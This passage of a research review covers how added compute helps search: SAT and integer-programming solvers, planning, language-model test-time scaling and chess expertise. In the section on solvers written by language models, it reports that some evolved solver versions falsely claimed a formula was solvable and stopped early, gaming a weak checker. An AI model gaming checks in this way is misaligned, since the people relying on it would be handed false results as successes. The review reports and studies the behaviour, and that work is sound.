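solutions. This average drops below one at about 5.2 clauses per variable. The actual switch from nearly always solvable to nearly always unsolvable comes earlier, at a critical ratio of about 4.27, because the few formulas that still have solutions tend to have many. Well below the critical ratio, there are so many solutions that a solver easily finds one. Well above it, guesses lead to contradictions quickly. Near it, the solver often has to make many guesses before anything goes wrong, so each dead end has many causes and the clause it yields rules out little.

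Industrial formulas have structure that a solver can use. In a circuit, a few inputs fix the values on thousands of wires, so one guess can determine a large part of the formula. The parts of a circuit also interact through relatively few connections, so a clause learned about one part tends to be short and reusable. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Fichte and colleagues write that there is still no good theoretical understanding of why solvers work in practice.

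The structure also has to suit the solver's method of reasoning. Some formulas consist of requirements that an odd or even number of variables in a group be true. CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for these formulas, as Green and colleagues point out, while Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for simultaneous equations, solves them in polynomial time.

### Old solvers on new machines

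Fichte and colleagues mainly compared new solvers on the 1999 machine with old solvers on the 2019 one. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 200.

| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
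| MapleSAT | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Each group solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

The interaction between hardware and solvers seems more important than which contributes more. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 problems on average. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The new machine let Grasp solve 3 more problems and MapleSAT 118 more.

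The choice of problems could explain part of this. The test set has a bell-shaped spread of difficulty, and many problems may have been just too hard for either improvement alone. But if we convert the shares solved into positions on a bell curve, the new machine still moves the old solvers by only 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for the new ones. Another possible cause is that programmers tuned the new solvers for modern hardware. Fichte and colleagues suspect this happened with MapleSAT, which was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new ones on the old machine.

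### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best quantities of several things, such as products to make, subject to limits like available labour and materials. All the relationships are proportional, and polynomial-time methods can solve the problem. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of warehouses to open, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem NP-hard.

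Solvers for mixed-integer programs first solve the problem without the whole-number requirement, which gives a limit on how good any whole-number solution can be. If that answer calls for 2.4 warehouses, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 and another with at least 3, and repeats the process on each. It can discard any branch whose limit is worse than the best whole-number solution found so far, much as alpha-beta pruning discards moves.

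In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the best commercial solvers from around 2001 with those from around 2020. They estimated how much hardware contributed by running the same code on machines from both periods, and how much algorithms contributed by running solvers from both periods on the same machine.

| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
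|---|---|---|
| Problems that both generations solved within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speed-up from hardware | about 20× | about 20× |
| Speed-up from algorithms | about 9× | about 50× |
| Combined | about 180× | about 1,000× |

These speed-ups include only problems that the old solvers could finish. Of 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average (geometric mean). A speed-up cannot be calculated for those 149 problems, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

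The measured speed-up depends heavily on how unsolved problems are counted. Koch and colleagues get an overall speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit if they treat each unsolved problem as having taken exactly an hour. With a 24-hour limit they get 335, and with a hundredfold penalty for unsolved problems they get 8,125. This may be one reason estimates vary so much. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the total progress since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude.

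The running times of the old solvers measure the effect of extra compute more directly. Running them for up to 24 hours instead of 2 solved only 14 more problems, while better algorithms added 149 in the 2017 collection alone. Koch and colleagues conclude that more and faster processors will do little to make unsolved problems solvable.

That seems very different from the SAT results, in which new solvers could solve twice as many problems on the new machine. The time limits probably explain some of the difference. After 15 minutes on a slow machine, many of the unsolved problems need only a little more computing. After a full day on a fast one, most of the remaining problems are much too hard, and the next few doublings hardly help.

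The largest speed-ups came from searching fewer nodes. On one problem, the old solver on an old machine examined 28,354 nodes in 32 hours, while the new solver on a new machine needed one node and less than three seconds. On another, the number of nodes fell only from 467,000 to 193,000, and the combined speed-up from solver and machine was 57-fold. Searching fewer nodes also makes modern hardware less useful than it could be. Manufacturers now add processor cores more than they raise the speed of each one, and extra cores mainly help a solver examine many nodes at once, so they are of little use when the solver needs only one.

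The choice of solver can matter more than either kind of progress. In earlier tests, the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average, but on a single problem the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. In such a case, using the fastest solver instead of the slowest gives the same speedup as about ten doublings of compute.

### The price of proving that nothing is better

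Planning programs show an even larger gap between methods. On Gripper, a problem about carrying balls between two rooms, Helmert and Röger report that two leading optimal planners each solved at most 8 of the 20 standard tasks within reasonable time and memory. Satisficing planners solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Good guidance contributed little even to the 8 successes, since a search without any heuristic also solved those tasks quickly.

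More compute would not have helped the optimal planners much. Each task has two more balls than the one before, which multiplies the number of states by nearly five at the eighth task, so doubling the compute would not be enough to handle even one more ball. The eighth task has 18 balls and about 50 million states, and the twentieth has 42 balls and about 4 × 10^15 states. Searching the same share of the twentieth task's states would take about 80 million times as much compute. Almost all of this work goes into ruling out shorter plans, as the proof in the theory section showed.

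The travelling salesman problem has the same feature. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and 85,900 cities have about 10^386,500 possible tours. A program that always goes to the nearest unvisited city needs very little computation, and its tour is typically about 25% longer than the shortest one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum.

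Researchers can establish this without knowing the best tour. They compare the tour they have with a lower limit on the length of any tour, which they compute by relaxing the problem as in integer programming. Closing the remaining gap takes the most computation. The largest problem that the essay lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities, less than a twentieth as many, and it took more than 136 years of processor time. A delivery company would rarely gain enough from the last 0.05% to justify that much computation.

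### A problem that splits into a million parts

Some questions do require a proof, such as whether we can divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², like 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 10^2,355 ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups.

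Their method, cube-and-conquer, uses two kinds of solver. The first splits the problem by choosing the variables whose values simplify the formula most, and the second, a CDCL solver, works on the resulting subproblems. The first split produced a million subproblems, which took about two minutes each on average. The subproblems were independent, so 800 processor cores finished in two days the work that would have taken one core about four years. For a problem like this, doubling the number of cores nearly halves the time.

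The problem has to be split well, however. Fixing 20 variables in every branch would also give about a million parts, but evenly deep trees perform badly on hard problems because some branches become easy much sooner than others. The split that Heule and colleagues used fixed between 12 and 49 variables per branch. They estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the splitter's default settings for this type of formula. Adjusting the settings by hand reduced this to 35,000, which saved as much time as using 8.6 times as many processors.

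Checking the answer also took a lot of computation. Answers to problems in NP are guaranteed to be easy to check only when the answer is yes. Anyone can check a valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but the proof that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 filled almost 200 terabytes and took another 16,000 processor hours to check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a stricter check by a program that had itself been proved correct. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor days, and checking it took 2,608.

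Most formulas don't split this neatly. The 2026 SAT Competition gave solvers three different amounts of hardware, and SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the best results:

| Processor cores | Time limit | Total core-seconds | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 | 300 |
| 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 | 301 |

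Using 800 cores instead of 32 allowed five times as much computation in a fifth of the time, but solved only one more problem. The comparison between 1 core and 32 is less direct because the winning solvers were different programs. Mallob's closest rival on 32 cores solved 282 problems, only 6 more than the best single-core solver, so extra processors are evidently hard to use well.

### Solvers and heuristics written by language models

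Researchers also use language models to improve the solvers themselves. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues had Claude models rewrite five leading SAT solvers from 2024 over 70 cycles. In each cycle, the models planned and coded a change, and the system tested the result on 400 problems. A full test took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

The best new solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, which the system had not seen, compared with 334 and 331 for that year's top two entrants. Most of the early progress came in the first 5 to 10 cycles, and later cycles added less. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners human-designed, but according to Green and colleagues, language models also helped create the first-placed solver.

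The system depended on strict checks. In an early trial of 20 cycles without a fixed set of rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some versions guessed that a formula had a solution and stopped early. A weak verifier would have rewarded such false answers.

Old solvers are easier to beat than current ones. Sun describes AutoSAT, which uses language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics. It beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but it beat the state-of-the-art Kissat on only 4.

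Green and colleagues instead gave up generality. They divided a large collection of formulas into 189 families by origin and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each. They gave the model 80% of a family's formulas and tested its solver on the rest. The average solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. Compared with the best of four past competition winners on each family, the new solvers were on average 12 times as fast, or 5 times as fast when the time for checking answers is included. They matched or beat those winners on 64% of families.

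Many of these solvers work out what problem the formula describes. One family of formulas encodes the problem of placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A general solver works only with true-or-false variables, but the specialised one detects the chessboard structure and shows that the task is impossible because there are more rooks than rows. Like Korf's macros for Rubik's Cube, such a solver is worth building when someone has many similar problems to solve.

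Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred prototypes into a general solver, which they say won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. SAtRes names a different program as the winner of the main single-processor track, so their solver probably won a narrower category. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page lists separate awards for AI-generated solvers, which can't win the regular prizes.

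Using a language model to guide the search while it runs has worked less well. Erata and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose where cube-and-conquer should split a formula. It solved 46 of the 100 test problems on its first attempt, compared with 52 for the best hand-made rule. With five attempts each, the two tied at 53. Another system, which ran a Monte Carlo tree search over possible splits for every problem, averaged 56.

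Speed is probably part of the reason. A solver makes an enormous number of small decisions, and a call to a language model takes far longer than a simple rule. Planning researchers avoid this delay by using the model only before the search begins. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), a language model reads a description of a type of planning task and writes several candidate heuristics as Python code. The system tests them on training tasks and keeps the best. This is a form of best-of-N in which the candidates are search heuristics instead of answers. Planners using these heuristics solved more tasks from a 2023 planning competition than planners using leading general-purpose ones. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) does the same with heuristics written in Rust, a faster programming language. Once the heuristic is compiled, a greedy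 search can use it at every node without calling the language model again.

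## Experiments with language models that think longer or try more often

A call to a language model is too slow for the small decisions inside a SAT solver, but the model can do the search itself. It can write out its reasoning, make several attempts and check its own work. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually measure inference compute in tokens because, for a given model, each token takes a similar amount of computation.

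The results depend heavily on what counts as success. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, while delivered accuracy is the share for which the system's final answer is right. Extra compute can affect the two very differently.

### Ways to spend more tokens

A model that answers immediately can use only the computation behind a few tokens. If it writes a chain of reasoning first, it can build on intermediate results and go back when a step looks wrong. Developers train reasoning models to do this, mainly by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. They often let users choose how much reasoning the model does.

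A model can also make many independent attempts, with one answer chosen by majority vote, by a score or with a verifier. In revision, the model reads its previous answer and any feedback, then writes a new answer. Tree search uses a step-level verifier to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. In a team of agents, several copies of a model share the work. For example, one may plan while others work on parts of the task or check the results.

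A model can make independent attempts at the same time, but it has to write a chain of reasoning in order. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on competition mathematics, using a model with 32 billion parameters. Longer chains needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but a majority vote over parallel attempts could reach that accuracy 1.6 times as fast.

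### The 2024 experiments

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from small open models. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising with more attempts for almost every model and task. On programming contest problems, the coverage of Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

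Making more attempts hardly improved the accuracy of the system's final answers when there was no automatic verifier. On competition mathematics, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts per problem and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

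Some of that coverage is probably luck. The tiny model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the same kind of mathematics problems. It can hardly have solved them by reasoning, but many of the answers are small whole numbers, and 10,000 guesses will match many of those. On the programming problems, every Pythia model stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues suspect these models saw too little code in training, but a working program is also much harder to produce by luck.

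Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how best to use a fixed amount of computation when answering a question. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers and trained a verifier to score individual steps. They sorted 500 mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Revision tended to work best on easier problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder problems could require a different approach, which favoured independent attempts or tree search.

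Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute. On problems that the model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute could also let it beat a model 14 times as large. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and more training worked better. The fourfold saving excludes the 2,048 attempts per problem used to measure difficulty, so a practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

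### Turning coverage into accuracy

Better verifiers have since closed part of the gap between coverage and accuracy. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for obscure facts that a model must find by searching a collection of web documents. Their method has the model split each question into separate requirements and look for evidence that a candidate answer meets each one, then returns the candidate that meets the largest share.

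Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 60.5% with up to four, 67.5% with up to 12 and 70.0% with up to 16. Each doubling of the maximum number of attempts added about five percentage points, with little sign of slowing. With up to 12 attempts, the small model overtook the larger GPT-5. Accuracy with majority voting barely changed, because the most common answer to this kind of question is often wrong.

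Zhao and colleagues also report that, with four attempts, their method picked a right answer 99.2% of the time when there was one, which implies coverage of about 61%. If every question had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have covered 93.5%. The model evidently kept failing on the same questions, and no verifier can help with that.

Choosing among the attempts was a bigger problem on xbench-DeepSearch, another web-research test. At least one of four attempts was correct on 66% of the questions, but the system's final answer was correct on only 53%, compared with 45% for a single attempt.

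Asking GPT-5-mini how confident it was in each answer worked almost as well on BrowseComp-Plus with four attempts, at 59.5%. The cruder scores levelled off as the number of attempts grew, as we would expect, because a noisy judge then has more candidates to misjudge. Zhao and colleagues used their own method to find ten faulty questions or reference answers among the 200, then corrected them, which may favour the method slightly.

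### Long tasks at large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models independently of their developers, has published curves of score against token budget that cover some of the widest ranges of budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five tests. They let each run continue far beyond the usual budget, replacing earlier text with summaries when it no longer fitted in the model's memory. The table shows the average gain in score from the top of the usual range to the largest budget tried.

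| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
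| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as much per doubling of the budget as scores on FrontierMath. TerminalBench looks almost saturated in the third column only because its budget rose by barely a third. The FrontierMath figure is based on just 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

These scores are closer to coverage than to delivered accuracy. A run could submit up to 999 answers, and it counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Some of the difference may come from guessing, since a model told that its answer is wrong can try another.

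McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback using only the first or the last submission. This lowered scores on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

The models usually stopped producing new answers before they used up their token budget. A run stopped when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On every test except TerminalBench, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended this way. On TerminalBench, about a third used up the whole budget. A larger budget can't help a model that keeps repeating itself, although a different set-up might have prompted it to try something else.

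Extra compute keeps helping longest on tasks where the model can tell whether it is succeeding. In AISI's hacking tests, the model has to find hidden text, called a "flag", on a vulnerable computer system. Finding the flag proves success, so coverage and accuracy differ little. AISI reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens per task.

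AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) expresses the same kind of results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Twenty times the compute gave about seven times the horizon, which would be a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. As with Elo and odds in chess, the pattern of returns depends on the scale used to measure performance.

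AISI also compared how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The tokens grew roughly in proportion to the human time or somewhat more slowly, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. (AISI's rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's implies a steeper rise.)

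This resembles a system that checks each step and redoes only the wrong ones, whose compute use grows linearly with the number of steps, and is very different from combinatorial explosion. Programming and hacking allow such checking because a model can run its code or test an attack as it goes. But the comparison includes only tasks that some model solved, so it would leave out any task on which the search exploded.

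The longest of these tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and no plateau in any of seven models. In the later data from McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models leveled off: Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get further, and its newer Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

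### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their runs to estimate what would happen if ten separate attempts shared the same total number of tokens.

| Test | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
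| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two tests in which the model only had to answer a question. On the other three, the model used tools and built on earlier work, and each attempt needed millions of tokens to achieve much. One long attempt was better on those tests when the total budget was smaller.

The right-hand column again measures coverage. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, users usually have no automatic way to find the good answer among the ten, so they might see much less of the gain than on the programming tests. Splitting also tended to help newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long attempt.

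### What an extra point costs

Brown and colleagues give prices for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, on 300 real software faults. At 0.72 cents per attempt, the costs work out as follows:

| Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost | Cost per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | |
| 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.63 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | $20 |

Five attempts by this cheap model fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o (24.0% for $39) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7% for $51). At 250 attempts it was still cheap per fault, but each extra percentage point cost about 32 times as much as before. These are also coverage figures, and the tests that judge each repair came with the programmers' own repair, so someone facing a new fault would not have them.

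For delivered accuracy, the cost can rise much faster. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBa*, measured majority voting with three small open models, mostly on competition mathematics:

| Attempts | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 8,000 | |
| 4 | 80.6% | 32,600 | 5,000 |
| 8 | 84.5% | 65,300 | 8,400 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 130,500 | 110,000 |

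The last eight attempts added almost nothing, even though at least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 91.4% of questions. Zhou and colleagues got the same 85.1% with 58,000 tokens. Their system starts with two attempts and a check that takes little compute. It stops if the answers agree and the check is favourable. Otherwise, it makes more attempts and has a stronger model judge the best candidates. Most of the token saving comes from stopping early.

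Planning and checking use a fixed amount of compute, which can make them harmful when the budget is small. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about company accounts. One version retrieved some evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches first, checked the arithmetic and citations in its answer, and tried again if the budget allowed.

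| Token budget per question | Single call | With planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the second version used all its tokens on the plan and had none left for an answer. Above 1,500 tokens, it always scored higher than the first, but only by three to five points. Most of the improvement in both versions came with larger limits, which let the model read more evidence. At the prices Nolasque and colleagues quote, raising the limit from 1,500 to 42,000 tokens costs at most an extra 18 cents per question, or about $9 per added point for every 1,000 questions.

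On the long hacking tasks, each doubling of compute raises the score by about the same amount, so each further gain requires more compute than the last. If each doubling adds five points, the next five points require as much additional compute as the total used so far.

### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they think. In one, the model must say how many fruits it has, given an apple, an orange and a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to work the irrelevant number into their answer. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's solution even if the question was trivial.

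In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, and the models mostly relied on it when they reasoned briefly. When they reasoned longer, they gave more weight to plausible but less useful facts, such as sleep and stress. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, models that reasoned at length sometimes tested one possibility after another without focus.

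Gema and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked models to use more or fewer tokens, and they compared longer and shorter answers that a model gave to the same question without instructions about length. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. The researchers also designed the tasks to bring out these failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

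The failures resemble those in best-of-N sampling, because a model that considers more interpretations of a question has more chances to find one that is wrong but appealing.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens, though they had plenty left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower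 of Hanoi did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen made three main objections. First, a solution for the larger towers is too long for the models' output limits, and some outputs included a note that the list of moves was being cut short. Second, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Third, the models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 disks when Lawsen asked for one.

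The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. Output limits can explain failures only on the larger towers. A tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At around ten tokens a move, that is about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that some of the models could write. But ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size.

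Small errors can account for much of the remaining collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes all 1,023 moves in about 36% of its attempts. At 99% per move, it completes them in only 0.003%. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore drop from near 100% to zero as the puzzle grows, even if the model's accuracy per move stays the same. Small errors don't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce long correct sequences for the Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs that takes only 11 moves.

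The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of search. A simple rule gives the next move, so the player never has to choose among branches. The large puzzles mostly measured whether a model could carry out a long procedure without making a mistake, and a model that can write and run a program doesn't need to carry out the procedure itself.

### Text and pictures

How much more recent models gain from extra reasoning still varies widely with the kind of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. A model passes a group only if all 16 of its answers are correct, from four attempts at each of the four questions.

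Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on visual questions, such as counting objects in a picture, fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

The strict scoring magnifies both numbers. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the questions, a fall from 97.5% to 55.1% would correspond to a drop of only about 3.5 points in its accuracy on a single attempt. Coverage hardly changed, since models almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right even at low effort. This suggests that on easy questions, extra thinking mainly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do.

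Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the study, most often a misjudged position or a wrong count. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, longer reasoning still starts from the wrong number. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, similarly found that changing the reasoning effort had only modest and mixed effects.

Even on text, a little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of all groups with no reasoning and 44.7% with high effort, and low effort gave 78% of that improvement. Kelly and colleagues also found a pattern similar to the earlier inverse-scaling result. In 8% of wrong answers, the model failed to account for a changed detail and either solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

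### Whether training moves the curve

Training a model to reason might only teach it to solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve within a hundred. The accuracy of the answers it delivers would then improve, but its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once, would not improve when it is allowed many attempts. Training might instead raise coverage at every number of attempts, so that the model solves problems it could not have solved before in any practical number of attempts.

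In 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original versions often solved more of the problems at least once. Training had made the models more likely to use approaches that usually worked and less likely to try others.

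The results for leading models look more like the second kind. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six tests analysed, and on several the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six tests and used fewer tokens per solution on four.

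AISI found that newer models also gain more from additional tokens. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks. The models also differ in size, training data and much else, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. That training probably does both things, and the small models Yue and colleagues tested may have had little room to learn new approaches.

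A better-trained model can also need far less thinking. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the groups using about 200 reasoning tokens per question on average, while Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen passed 68.9% using nearly 14,000. Companies count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 67-fold difference.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score. Jones's figure for the board game Hex was 15. Substituting inference for training works better for smaller models on easy tasks than on long, hard ones. In every period MIRI examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens,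 and models with more training compute scored higher with any given amount of inference compute.

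## Studies of human experts

People can also spend more time on a problem or bring better training to it. Psychologists have asked since the 1940s which of these makes an expert, and much of their evidence comes from chess. Experts might examine more possibilities than novices, which for a machine would be more search, or they might examine about as many but see better ones, which would be a better heuristic.

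### Thinking aloud and remembering positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The players ranged from world champions to good amateurs. In his results, published in 1946, the best players chose better moves but did not consider many more of them. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. They stood out by turning to the promising moves earlier. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet recounts de Groot's judgement that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

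William Chase and Herbert Simon looked for the source of this advantage in memory. In 1973 they showed a position to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked each to rebuild it. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. With pieces placed at random, the master did hardly better than the others. The master therefore remembered real positions better by recognising familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and not through a better general memory. They proposed that each chunk also brings suitable moves to mind, so that a master has good candidates before any search begins.

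This experiment had one player at each level. A later study, *Expert Chess Memory*, found that masters use considerably larger chunks than the 1973 master did. Neither result proves that chunks cause good moves, because anyone who studies chess for years will remember positions well, whether or not that memory helps them play.

### Playing with less time

If experts mostly recognise good moves, cutting their thinking time should weaken their play only a little. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon tested this with matches in which Garry Kasparov played a national team of four to eight players at once, which left him only a fraction of the usual time for each move. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), they reported that he played only slightly below his tournament strength. Gobet later added four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo points,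 compared with a tournament rating of roughly 2700 to 2800. If Kasparov had a sixth of the usual time, which is 2.6 halvings, each halving lowered his performance by less than 50 points. However, his results varied widely between matches, with the middle half spanning about 200 points.

Bruce Burns (2004) studied blitz chess tournaments, in which players have less than 5% of the usual time. Players' blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings, so their ranking changes little when everyone has to hurry. But they could all be playing much worse, since an equal loss of quality would leave the ranking unchanged.

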